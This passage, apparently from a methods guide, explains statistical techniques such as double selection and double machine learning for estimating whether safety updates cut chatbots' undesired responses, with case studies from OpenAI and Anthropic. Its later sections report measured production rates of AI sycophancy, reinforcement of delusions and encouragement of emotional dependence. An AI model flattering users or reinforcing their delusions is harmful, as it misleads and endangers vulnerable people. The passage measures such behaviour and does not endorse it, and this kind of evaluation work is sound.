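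Even with a well-chosen benchmark, "as strong as" can be defined in different ways. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that there are many formal definitions of the relative importance of observed and omitted variables, and that each leads to a different robustness check. The results can differ widely. In one example, *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) calculates a breakdown point, which is how strong the omitted variables must be, relative to the observed ones, for a conclusion to fail. For support for cutting spending on the poor, the breakdown point was about 3% when the analysis put no limit on the omitted variables' effect on the outcome, and 54% when it limited that effect too. Seen alone, the first figure could suggest that the finding is very fragile, and the second that it is reasonably sturdy.

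One defence of benchmarking is that the bias formula does not assume that missing variables resemble recorded ones. The formula gives the strength a confounder would need to produce a given bias, and comparison with recorded covariates is just one way to judge whether that strength is realistic. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* accepts that such comparisons can help researchers choose values when there is a separate reason to think the bias from missing variables is similar to the bias from leaving out recorded ones. This seems right, but the argument for similarity then has to come from knowledge of the product, and a benchmark adds little without that argument.

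An evaluator who has the stored prompts can sometimes do better than a benchmark by measuring the suspected confounder on a small sample. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random prompts from each period and find that determined attempts to extract dangerous information, which the log doesn't label, rose from 3% to 5%. If the undesired-response rate is 10 points higher for these attempts than for other prompts, the omitted-variable formula puts the bias at 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. Sampling error in the estimated rise gives this bias a 95% margin of about 0.17 points either way, so a precise estimate might require reading several thousand prompts. This method works only for confounders that someone has thought of and that can be recognized from the prompt.

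## Double selection and other automatic ways of choosing controls

Logs often contain more candidate covariates than anyone can sensibly choose among. Suppose a chatbot's log labels each conversation with one of 20 topics, 15 languages, 4 client types (such as the website or a phone app) and 3 subscription plans. Coding these labels takes 38 yes-or-no variables. Covering combinations of two labels, such as medical questions in Portuguese, takes another 437.

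Choosing controls by hand from 475 candidates is hard and gives the analyst a lot of freedom. A developer that tries many sets of controls will probably find one that makes its intervention look better than it is, perhaps without meaning to. A fixed selection rule removes some of that freedom. However, keeping the covariates that predict undesired responses is a bad rule, although it is the most obvious one.

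### Why selecting on the outcome alone fails

The usual tool for automatic selection is the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients. If Ŷᵢ is the predicted outcome for conversation i, βⱼ is the coefficient on covariate j and n is the number of conversations, the lasso minimises

average of (Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)² + (λ/n) × Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first term measures how badly the regression fits. The second penalizes every nonzero coefficient, so many coefficients are exactly zero. The analyst keeps only the covariates whose coefficients are not zero. A larger penalty level, λ, leaves fewer covariates.

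Statisticians developed the lasso for prediction, where dropping a covariate with a small coefficient does little harm. But dropping such a covariate can seriously bias an effect estimate if the covariate shifted a lot between the periods, because the omitted-variable formula gives the bias as the coefficient times the shift.

For example, take 10,000 conversations, half from before a launch and half from after it, with an undesired-response rate of about 5%. A flag marks conversations from a phone app whose share of traffic rises from 20% to 80%. App conversations have an undesired-response rate 1 percentage point higher than the rest, whichever model answers them.

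The outcome's standard deviation is about 21.8 points. With the period held fixed, the flag has a variance of 0.16, so the standard error of its coefficient is 21.8 / √(10,000 × 0.16), or about 0.55 points. Its expected t-value is about 1 / 0.55 = 1.8, just below the usual 1.96 cutoff for significance. An analyst who keeps only significant covariates would drop the flag in about 55% of samples.

The lasso is even stricter. Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen did the main work on this problem, and their *Supplementary Appendix* (2013) explains that with a single covariate the lasso behaves like a conservative t-test. With 10,000 observations, the appendix's version of that test has a cutoff of about 3.9, and the flag's t-statistic would fall short of it about 98% of the time.

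Without the flag, the estimated effect of the intervention is biased by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points. Its standard error is 0.44 points, so the bias is about 1.4 standard errors, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true effect about 72% of the time. If the intervention did nothing, the developer would report a statistically significant change in 28% of samples instead of 5%.

Collecting more data initially makes this problem worse. With 40,000 conversations, the flag's expected t-value doubles to 3.7, but the cutoff rises to 4.2, so the test still drops the flag about 70% of the time. The standard error halves while the bias stays the same, so in samples where the flag is dropped, the confidence interval contains the true value only about 21% of the time. With 160,000 conversations, the test almost always keeps the flag and the problem disappears for this confounder, but at any sample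 size, confounders just too weak to detect remain dangerous.

The flag is easy to detect in a regression of the period on the covariates. The probability that a conversation took place after the launch is 80% if it came from the app and 20% if it did not, and the t-value of this difference is about 75. An analyst who also looks for covariates that predict the intervention will therefore keep the flag.

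| | Flag dropped | Flag kept |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.6 points | 0 |
| Standard error | 0.44 points | 0.55 points |
| Typical total error (root mean square) | 0.74 points | 0.55 points |
| Coverage of a 95% interval | 72% | 95% |

Keeping the flag makes the standard error 25% larger, because the regression can no longer use the part of the before-and-after contrast that coincides with the app's growth. The estimate is still more accurate overall.

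### The double-selection procedure

Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2011), in *Inference on Treatment Effects After Selection Amongst High-Dimensional Controls*, turn this idea into a general method. Applied to a before-and-after comparison, it has three steps:

1. Run a lasso of the outcome on all candidate covariates, leaving the intervention out, and note which covariates have nonzero coefficients.
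2. Run a lasso of the intervention on the same candidates, and note which covariates have nonzero coefficients.
3. Run an ordinary regression of the outcome on the intervention and every covariate noted in either step. The coefficient on the intervention is the estimated effect, and the usual robust standard errors apply.

The lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps towards zero, so double selection uses it only to choose covariates. A final ordinary regression then estimates their coefficients afresh.

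The first two steps can be run in either order, but the intervention lasso is essential because the outcome lasso can miss a confounder. The outcome lasso leaves out the intervention, so a covariate's coefficient there combines its own effect with the effect of the intervention that accompanies it. In the phone-app example, the combined coefficient is 1 + 0.6τ, where τ is the effect of the intervention in points. If the intervention lowers the undesired-response rate by 1.67 points, the two parts cancel, and app conversations have the same overall rate as the others. The outcome lasso would then have no association to detect between the flag and the outcome, however large the sample.

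Belloni and colleagues recommend setting the penalty to λ = 2c√n × Φ⁻¹(1 − γ/2p), with c = 1.1 and γ = 0.05. Here p is the number of candidate covariates, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a value on the standard normal scale. They also scale the penalty for each covariate to the noise in the data. With 200 uncorrelated candidates, a covariate needs a t-value of about 4 to be selected. The analyst can add covariates to the final regression based on prior knowledge, even if neither lasso selected them, as long as the additions don't greatly outnumber the selected ones.

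The method's guarantee rests on two equations:

Y = τA + g(X) + ζ

A = m(X) + v

Here X is the recorded covariates, the functions g and m describe how they affect the outcome and the intervention respectively, and ζ and v are the corresponding noise terms. ζ averages zero for any values of the intervention and covariates, which is selection on observables again. Belloni and colleagues assume this and do not claim to test it.

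Their additional assumption is approximate sparsity. In words, a small number of covariates, whose identities the analyst need not know, must account for nearly all of the confounding. In symbols, a linear combination of at most s of the p candidates must approximate each of g and m with a typical error no larger than a constant times √(s/n), and s must be small enough that

s² × log²(max(p, n)) / n → 0

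as the sample grows. With 10,000 conversations and 475 candidates, the expression equals about 0.2 if five covariates matter and 0.85 if ten do. The theorem describes a limit and gives no cutoff for a particular sample, but ten important covariates would already be a lot for a log of this size.

The lassos don't have to find exactly the right covariates, and each can miss some as long as those it keeps still approximate g or m well. Belloni and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because earlier justifications for inference after selection often assumed perfect selection.

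Their simulations used 100 observations, 200 covariates and a true effect of 0.5, with coefficients that shrank quickly from the first covariate to the last. They compared double selection with a single lasso of the outcome on the covariates and the treatment. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulated datasets in which a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true effect.

| Variation in the treatment explained by covariates | Variation in the outcome explained by covariates | Single selection | Double selection |
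|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20.5% | 6.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 80% | 0% | 98.7% | 7.4% |
| 80% | 80% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

Single selection works acceptably in the second row and fails almost completely in the last two. In the 0% rows, the covariates' direct effect on the outcome offsets their effect through the treatment, which is the cancellation described above. Double selection's error rate stays close to 5% in every row, but it was 8% to 10% when the noise was uneven.

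### Abortion and crime

Belloni and colleagues then reanalysed a 2001 study in which the economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt concluded that legal abortion had reduced crime in the United States about two decades later. The data contain 576 observations, covering 48 states over 12 years. The original study controlled for eight state characteristics, such as income and the number of police. The reanalysis expanded these to 251 candidates by adding squares, interactions, trends and each state's starting conditions. Every version also included a separate effect for each year. The table gives the estimated effect of the abortion rate on each type of crime, with standard errors in brackets.

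| Controls | Violent crime | Property crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | −0.152 (0.034) | −0.108 (0.022) | −0.204 (0.068) |
| All 251 | 0.294 (0.472) | −0.068 (0.157) | 0.321 (1.109) |
| Chosen by double selection | −0.087 (0.181) | −0.094 (0.051) | 0.006 (0.280) |

With all 251 controls, the estimates are too noisy to be useful. Double selection kept 8 to 14 of them, about as many as the original study used, yet the effects on violent crime and murder could now be large in either direction. Only the estimated effect on property crime stayed near its original value, and it was no longer significant at the 5% level.

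Most of the new controls came from the lasso that predicted abortion rates. For murder, the lasso that predicted crime selected nothing. The original analysis had left out states' initial abortion rates, which were closely related to how those rates changed later. The selected variables explained no more than 12% of the variation in crime but 90% to 94% of the variation in abortion, which left little independent variation in abortion from which to estimate an effect.

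Belloni and colleagues say that the original estimates may still represent the true effects, but that accepting them requires believing that initial conditions do not belong in the equation. In a chatbot evaluation, likewise, if double selection adds covariates that changed sharply at the launch, the evaluator will probably get a similar estimate with a much wider interval.

### When both lassos miss a confounder

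Double selection fails when a confounder is too weak for either lasso to detect. *Omitted variable bias of Lasso-based inference methods* (Wüthrich and Zhu, 2019) shows that this can happen routinely, even in large samples with very few confounders.

In Wüthrich and Zhu's basic simulation, the treatment has no effect. Five of the 200 covariates affect both treatment and outcome, each with a coefficient of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They then changed only how much the covariates varied. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the omitted-variable formula to their design.

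| Observations | Candidates | Standard deviation of each covariate | Confounders selected | Bias, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 0.05 | almost always none | 0.3 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.15 | almost always none | 2.3 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.5 | almost always all five | 0 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 | almost always none | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.15 | almost always all five | 0 |

The bias is largest when the covariates vary moderately. It is small when they barely vary, because they then cause little confounding, and zero when they vary enough for the lassos to find them. Increasing the sample to 10,000 moves the range where the bias is large towards weaker confounders but does not eliminate it. Rescaling the covariates does not help, because doubling a covariate's spread halves its coefficient.

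Low variation is common in chat logs because any yes-or-no flag for a rare kind of conversation varies little. A flag present in 2.3% of conversations has a standard deviation of 0.15, and one present in 0.25% has a standard deviation of 0.05.

Suppose the 10,000 conversations in the earlier example include 20 rare kinds of risky prompt. Each kind grows from 0.5% to 0.9% of traffic at the launch and has an undesired-response rate 6 points above the rest. The expected t-value for each kind is about 2.4 in the intervention equation and 2.3 in the outcome equation, well below the cutoff of about 4, so double selection will usually drop nearly all of them. Each omission biases the estimate by 0.4% of 6 points, or 0.024 points. If all 20 are missing, the total bias is 0.48 points, or 1.1 standard errors, and a 95% interval covers the true effect only about 80% of the time.

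An analyst who knew the product could fix this by merging the 20 flags into one for "risky prompt". The share of prompts with the merged flag rises from 10% to 18%, and the flag has a t-value above 11 in the intervention equation, so both lassos will keep it. Very detailed labels can therefore make automatic selection worse.

These findings are consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as samples grow and implies little about a particular sample. They are also consistent with the earlier simulations, where the coefficients fell quickly and made the main confounders easy to find. Belloni and colleagues state that their results do not cover models with many small coefficients. Wüthrich and Zhu present their work as a warning about relying on the theory, and agree that double selection is a significant improvement on selecting once. A later paper, *Estimation in high-dimensional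 linear regression* (2025), accepts their finding and proposes keeping the two selection steps but replacing the lasso with another algorithm, Autometrics.

Wüthrich and Zhu also tested double selection on real data, estimating how eligibility for a 401(k), an American retirement savings plan, affects household wealth. With all 9,915 households and 167 candidate controls, double selection gave an estimate of $6,624, close to the $6,752 from an ordinary regression with every control. The estimate with no controls was $35,670. In random subsamples of 400, 800 and 1,600 households, the double selection estimate could be far from the full-sample one and depended heavily on the penalty.

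They suggest three precautions. One is to raise both penalties by 50% and see whether the estimate moves, but this check can give false reassurance. In the example with 20 rare kinds of prompt, the recommended penalties already drop nearly all of them, so raising the penalties changes almost nothing and the biased estimate looks stable. Lowering the penalties would reveal more, but Wüthrich and Zhu found that this is not a reliable fix, because a lower penalty can let in many irrelevant covariates and cause other biases when the true effect is not zero.

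Their second suggestion is to add controls from prior knowledge, as Belloni and colleagues also recommend. The third is to skip selection and run an ordinary regression with every candidate control, using standard errors designed for many controls. This requires more observations than candidates. In their simulations, this regression was unbiased, and its confidence intervals were somewhat wider but had close to the right coverage.

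For a large chat log, the third option seems the best starting point, because the analyst doesn't have to worry about what the lasso might drop and loses little precision. With 10,000 conversations, 475 irrelevant covariates would explain about 5% of the variation in the intervention by chance, which increases the standard error by only 2% or 3%. Double selection becomes valuable when there are nearly as many candidate covariates as conversations, or more, for instance when the analyst adds three-way combinations or thousands of features extracted from the text.

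### Double machine learning

Double selection assumes that a linear combination of a few covariates describes the confounding well enough. Double machine learning drops this assumption and lets the analyst use any prediction method, such as a neural network or a large collection of decision trees.

The simplest version is partialling out. One model predicts the outcome from the covariates, and another predicts the intervention from them. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the intervention. With ℓ̂ for the predicted outcome and m̂ for the predicted probability of the intervention, the estimate is

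τ̂ = Σ (Aᵢ − m̂ᵢ)(Yᵢ − ℓ̂ᵢ) / Σ (Aᵢ − m̂ᵢ)²

If both models are ordinary linear regressions on the same covariates, this gives exactly the same number as a regression that includes those covariates. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) presents double selection as an alternative to this procedure when both models are lassos.

Machine-learning models make errors, and the formula is designed to limit the damage. Let e_A be the error in the predicted probability of the intervention and e_Y the error in the predicted outcome. In a large sample the bias is

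E[ e_A × (e_Y − τ e_A) ] / E[ (A − m̂)² ]

Every term in the numerator contains a product of two errors, so an error in the outcome model alone causes no bias, and small errors in both models cause very little. Statisticians call this property orthogonality, and double selection has it too. Belloni and colleagues say that it "immunizes" the estimate against crude modelling of the covariates.

In the phone app example, suppose the intervention has no effect and both models omit the flag. The intervention model predicts 50% for everyone when the true probability is 20% or 80%, so its error, e_A, is 0.3 in size. The outcome model is off by 0.5 points in the same direction. The bias is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.6 points, as before. If the intervention model uses the flag correctly, e_A and the bias are both zero, even if the outcome model still omits it. If each model captures four fifths of the flag's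 influence, the bias is about 0.04 points.

The theory therefore holds even when the models' errors shrink slowly as the number of conversations, n, grows. Each model's typical error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 conversations. The product of the two errors then shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is on the scale of 1/√n, or 0.01 in this example.

The bias formula holds only if the prediction errors are unrelated to the noise in the conversations being analysed. A flexible model violates this condition when it predicts the data it was trained on. In the extreme case, it memorises which conversations came after the launch, so A − m̂ is zero for every conversation, leaving nothing to estimate the effect with. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the data into, say, five parts, training the models on four and predicting the fifth, and repeating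 until every conversation has a prediction from models that were not trained on it. Chat logs should be split by user. If one person's conversations fall into several parts, a model can recognise that person, and the training and prediction data are not fully separate.

Like an ordinary regression, partialling out gives most weight to kinds of conversation that are common both with and without the intervention. An analyst who wants the average effect on a particular traffic mix can use a doubly robust estimator instead. It predicts each conversation's outcome with and without the intervention, then corrects the average difference using the prediction errors, weighted by the inverse probabilities from Chernozhukov and colleagues' bias bound. The estimator is called doubly robust because its estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the probability model is right.

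Analysts who use lassos in such an estimator have to decide whether the two models should use the same controls. *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a procedure that gives each model only the covariates its own lasso selected. That would be enough for the phone app, because the probability model would keep the flag. But in one of the paper's test scenarios, both models are misspecified, each with a different single group of covariates, and double robustness gives no protection there. Belloni and colleagues prefer to give both models every covariate that either lasso selected, which worked best in their extensive computational experiments.

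However flexible its models are, double machine learning still needs selection on observables and overlap.

### Choosing candidates with a causal diagram

An analyst can instead use a causal diagram to choose a set of covariates that blocks every non-causal path between the intervention and the outcome. This choice does not depend on t-values, so a weak confounder in a small sample is no more likely to be dropped than a strong one in a large sample. The analyst can also use the diagram to rule out mediators and colliders, which methods that select controls by predictive power cannot distinguish from confounders.

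However, a diagram is only as reliable as the knowledge used to draw it. Few people could draw a credible one with 475 variables, and a diagram doesn't show whether the effect of prompt length is linear or curved. Automatic methods are better at that kind of question.

The two approaches therefore work best in sequence. The analyst first uses a diagram with a few broad groups of variables (what the user brings to the conversation, what the product adds, what happens after the first answer) to decide which columns of the log can be candidate controls. Double selection or double machine learning is then applied to only those columns. Skipping the diagram is particularly risky in a before-and-after comparison, because the intervention equation is used to find anything that changed at the launch.

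The intervention itself caused many of the changes between the two periods. Suppose an update teaches a model to ask a clarifying question before answering, and the share of conversations in which it does so rises from 10% to 70%. The undesired-response rate is 3% with a question and 7% without one, both before and after the update, so the update lowers the overall rate from 6.6% to 4.2%. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, the flag for a clarifying question predicts the period with a t-value of about 77. Double selection is therefore certain to include it as a control, and the estimated effect of the update in the final regression is zero. The more an intervention changes the model's behaviour, the more of its effects the second lasso will select as controls.

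Evaluators can prevent most of this by limiting the candidate controls to what was logged before the model's first response and by using the same version of any automatic labeler for both periods.

### Covariates that reveal the date

Some covariates that the intervention didn't change still predict the period almost perfectly. These may include an app's version number, a field that the company began logging that month, or a topic label for that week's news. If one or more covariates together determine the period exactly, the regression cannot separate their effects from the intervention's. Most software then silently drops one of the variables, and it may drop the wrong one.

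Near-perfect prediction is more common and harder to notice. The standard error grows by a factor of 1 / √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation in the intervention that the controls explain:

| Share explained by the controls | Factor | Standard error with 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.44 points |
| 36% (the phone app) | 1.25 | 0.55 points |
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.4 points |
| 99% | 10 | 4.4 points |

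In the last row, an intervention that cut undesired responses from 5% to zero would be barely distinguishable from one that did nothing.

Analysts can see the wide interval, but they are less likely to notice that controls unrelated to the outcome also magnify any remaining confounding, as the make of phone did in the earlier example. If news topics and version numbers explain 90% of the variation in the intervention and are unrelated to an unrecorded confounder, a remaining bias of 0.1 points becomes 1 point. Double selection tends to include such variables because its second step selects covariates that predict the intervention, whether or not they affect the outcome. An analyst who is confident that a column only records the date should remove it from the candidates.

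A feature that exists only after the launch, like the voice mode released on the same day as a filter in the earlier example, may also affect the outcome. In that case, removing it from the candidate controls doesn't solve the problem. If the lassos keep a flag for voice, the regression in effect estimates the filter's effect from text conversations alone. If they drop it, the estimate mixes the effect of the filter with that of the voice mode. The first estimate is usable, but only for text, and the regression output won't show that restriction. In a doubly robust estimator, the probability of the intervention for voice conversations is 1, so the weight for the missing comparison, 1 / (1 − 1), is undefined. Analysts often cap the weights, which lets the calculation run but doesn't supply the missing data.

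A simple check is to plot the predicted probability of the intervention for conversations from each period. If the two distributions hardly overlap, the analyst should find which covariates separate them before looking at the estimated effect.

### Confounders that no column records

No selection method can recover a confounder that the log does not contain. If users with harmful intentions became more common after the launch, intent is a confounder, but neither lasso can select it at any penalty level because the log has no column for it. Other columns may partly stand in for intent. People who try to extract dangerous information may write longer prompts or use newer accounts, and controlling for prompt length and account age would then remove part of the bias. The rest would stay in the estimate, and the confidence interval would not account for it.

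"We selected from 475 controls" sounds more convincing than "we adjusted for topic and language", but the additional 437 controls in the example are all combinations of the same four labels. They let the analyst adjust more flexibly for those labels but add no information about intent. A sensitivity analysis is therefore as necessary after automatic selection as after selection by hand.

Few published studies appear to apply these methods to chatbots. One search of the preprint server arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards returned six results, and none applied double selection to a safety intervention in a deployed language model. The search did not cover journals, company reports or the rest of the web, so examples may well exist.

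There are also reasons to expect few applications of double selection. When a model launches to everyone at once, the old and new systems never run at the same time, and the method needs that overlap. In a randomised rollout, a plain comparison is already unbiased, and *An introduction to Causal Modelling* notes that the double lasso can then serve only to improve precision. Double selection is best suited to the cases in between, such as an optional new model or an update that reaches different apps in different weeks. The old and new systems then run side by side, and the log may record much of what determined who got which system.

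## Before-and-after rates from production traffic

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that undesired responses had fallen by 65% to 80% between two versions of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company released the first version on 15 August. It released the second on 3 October, after training it to respond better to people in distress.

### Three measurements of the October 2025 update

OpenAI published three kinds of result in each of three domains. It estimated how much the rate of undesired responses fell in production traffic. It also ran both versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations per domain and used automated graders to score the responses. Finally, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

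| Domain | Fall in production traffic | Undesired responses on difficult test sets | Fall according to clinicians (baseline GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 73% to 8% (a fall of 89%) | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% (61%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% to 3% (94%) | 42% |

OpenAI gives the test results as the percentage of responses that complied with its standard, and the third column subtracts those scores from 100%.

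Changes in traffic cannot affect the third column, because both models answered the same prompts. But OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad responses, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the sets were built around cases its existing models handled poorly. That choice favours the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of sensitive conversations, but their failures are unrelated. On a test set made up only of the old model's failures, the old model fails every time and the new one fails 10% of the time, so failures appear to fall by 90% even though the models are equally safe. OpenAI's sets were less extreme, since the August model's pass rates on them were between 27% and 77%, but part of the measured fall could still come from this selection.

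The choice of test set also matters within a domain. The addendum has two self-harm scores, one for users who express an intent to harm themselves and one for requests for instructions. Undesired responses fell by 47% on the first (from 12.6% to 6.7%) and by 44% on the second (from 19.5% to 11.0%), compared with 61% on the set in the table. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

The clinicians' figures cannot confirm the production figures, because the two sets have different baselines. If the August version of GPT-5 was already safer than GPT-4o, the clinicians would have found a smaller improvement between August and October than the one in the table, and if it was less safe, a larger one.

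Disagreement among graders also makes an improvement look smaller. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of responses. If each clinician independently mislabeled 15% of responses, two of them would agree about 74% of the time. With that much error, a true fall in undesired responses from 50% to 10% would appear as a fall from 50% to 22%, a relative reduction of 56% instead of 80%.

All nine comparisons favour the new model, and six of them do not depend on how traffic changed. A change in what people asked is therefore very unlikely to account for all of the improvement in production. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

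### Several safeguards in the same weeks

The model update came with other safeguards: routing, break reminders and wider access to crisis hotlines. OpenAI's post gives no dates for the last two, but routing started before the model update. On 28 September, five days before the update, the programmer Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company had begun testing a system that sends individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a reasoning model or to GPT-5.

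Of these safeguards, retraining changes what a model writes, routing has a different model write the response, and a reminder to take a break may end a long conversation before it goes wrong.

Routing also changes which conversations each model answers. Suppose the default model answers 1,000 sensitive messages a day and 4% of its responses are undesired, while GPT-4o answers 200 and 12% are undesired. The rate across both models is 5.3%. The developer then routes GPT-4o's 200 messages to the default model, which gives undesired responses to 8% of them because they are harder than its usual messages. The rate across both models falls by about an eighth, to 4.7%, but the default model's own rate rises from 4% to 4.7% even though the model hasn't changed.

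Readers of OpenAI's post need to know which of these rates OpenAI measured. The post attributes the 65% fall in the mental-health domain to the GPT-5 update. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to both the model and the other safeguards, and there it uses the plural "our models". The two figures may therefore cover different sets of responses.

### Rare conversations and missing details

OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These messages are hard to find, but there are many of them. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025, and 0.01% of that is roughly 260,000.

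Suppose 100 of a million messages are genuine cases, and an automated detector flags 95% of them and 0.1% of the other messages. It then flags 95 genuine cases and about 1,000 false alarms, so more than 90% of the flagged messages are false alarms. If 10% of responses to the genuine cases and 0.5% of responses to the false alarms are undesired, the undesired-response rate among flagged messages is 1.3%.

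Now suppose the school term begins, and students writing essays about schizophrenia double the number of false alarms. The rate among flagged messages drops to 0.9%, a fall of 30%, even though the model, the detector and the people in distress have not changed. OpenAI's comparison ran from August to October, when many schools and universities go back. The company acknowledges that it accepts some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on its numbers. It also says that its prevalence estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behaviour change.

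OpenAI's post leaves out most of what a reader would need to check the production figures:

- the undesired-response rates themselves, since it publishes only the percentage falls
- the dates of the traffic samples and the number of responses graded
- a margin of error
- any adjustment for topic, country, type of user or severity
- whether one version of the detector and the grading standard covered both samples

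OpenAI may have done some of this work without describing it. The mental-health estimate also applies to "challenging conversations", a term the post does not define for production traffic.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, also from OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), gives an idea of the missing rates. The paper mainly tests a way to forecast a model's behaviour before release, but it also reports how often failures occurred in production. In GPT-5.2's traffic from December 2025 and January 2026, about 5 responses in 100,000 gave unsafe assistance involving self-harm, 3.5 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and 12.6 encouraged harmful dependence on the chatbot. These figures can't fill the gaps in the October post because they cover only the "Thinking" versions of the models, which reason before answering, and exclude business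 accounts and conversations with attached files.

At such low rates, chance strongly affects the comparison. If the self-harm rate fell by 65% from 5 in 100,000, then 200,000 random responses from each period would contain about 10 failures before and 3 or 4 after. The difference would be statistically significant less than half the time. A developer would need to grade about half a million responses from each period for an 80% chance of detecting this fall. Grading only flagged conversations takes much less work, but the result then depends on which conversations are flagged.

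Suppose severe conversations make up 30% of the sample and have an undesired-response rate of 20%, while mild ones have a rate of 2%. For a change in the mix of conversations alone to lower the overall rate by 65%, the severe share would have to fall to about 3%. That seems unlikely within a few weeks unless the detector changed too. A smaller shift is quite plausible, though, and if the severe share fell to 22%, the overall rate would drop by about a fifth.

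### Later reports by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes that carry relevant facts from one conversation to a later one. All the results come from internal tests, such as a 50% improvement in "safe-response performance" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The post gives no production rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the October improvement lasted.

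Williams and colleagues report that responses encouraging emotional dependence rose from 12.6 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2's traffic to 32.1 in GPT-5.4's traffic of March 2026. This compares winter traffic with spring traffic, so the two rates alone cannot show how much of the increase came from the new model.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 production conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised excessively, in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained its next models on synthetic conversations about relationships, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that topic.

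The comparison between the models comes from a stress test instead of production traffic. Anthropic had the new models continue conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The test keeps the user's messages fixed, so it misses any change in how people react to a new model. Such changes could matter because sycophancy was twice as common (18% against 9%) in conversations where the user disputed Claude's answer. A franker model may provoke more disputes and so have more opportunities to give in.

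Anthropic notes that many things change between generations of models, and that without a counterfactual it cannot say how much the new training data contributed.

### How much rates move when the model stays the same

Developers would not need counterfactuals if the rates were stable between updates. Some public logs can be used to check whether the rates are stable, because they contain months of traffic to a pinned snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model.

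Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, mainly studied how users react to refusals in WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with OpenAI's models through a free website. He also tracked the refusal rate of a GPT-4-Turbo snapshot from November 2023, which refused 8.4% of first requests that month and 25.4% in March 2024. The snapshot's name was the same in at least 99.7% of the conversations, and the settings that control the randomness of its responses were constant in almost all of them.

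The same change in reverse would be a fall of 67%, slightly more than OpenAI's estimate for self-harm. If the website had introduced a new safeguard in January 2024, much of the increase in refusals would have looked like the safeguard's effect in a before-and-after comparison.

The figures come from an unusual sample. Kireyev kept only conversations whose opening message had a raised score on OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how risky a text is, so the refusal rate across all of WildChat's traffic was lower than in this sample. About 93% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. One request, for a story in which a film character hypnotises her cousin, appears ten times word for word, and the model refused it nine times. A few persistent users can shift the rate in a sample like this, and people who resubmit refused requests push it up. ChatGPT's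 traffic is probably steadier because it comes from hundreds of millions of users.

An increase in risk scores alone would have had to be very large to explain the change. The snapshot refused 42% of prompts in the highest band of moderation scores. If it refused 5% of all others (an assumed figure), the share of prompts in that band would have had to grow from 9% to 55%. More likely, the kinds of request changed in ways that a single risk score does not capture.

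Williams and colleagues looked for similar movement in ChatGPT by comparing how much the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour varied during a single model's deployment with how much they changed between GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The median type varied more within a deployment than between models, but the opposite was true for the quarter of types that varied most. The rate of hateful responses, for instance, rose from 11.4 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 38.0 with GPT-5.1, then fell to 17.8 with GPT-5.2.

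The researchers caution that OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during each deployment. Some of the variation within a deployment therefore reflects changes to the product as well as changes in traffic. Chance probably contributed too. The paper lists about 200,000 sampled conversations for GPT-5 over some 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from samples of that size, a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average, and its weekly rate would fluctuate even if nothing had changed.

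An evaluator can allow for all of these sources of variation by calculating the same before-and-after difference around many dates with no intervention. If differences of 30% are common on such dates, a fall of 30% after a launch is weak evidence. Outside researchers can apply the same idea to public data. Munira and Manikonda (2026), in *The Day My Chatbot Changed*, linked 210,840 reviews of the chatbot app Character AI to the version in use at the time. The average rating moved by about 0.3 stars, up or down, from one version to the next, so a drop of 0.3 stars after a particular update would not be unusual. They point out that their data cannot fully separate the effect of a version from outside influences.

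### One personality and most of the goblins

A single optional setting can account for most occurrences of a behavior in production traffic. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and rose again with GPT-5.4 the following March. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

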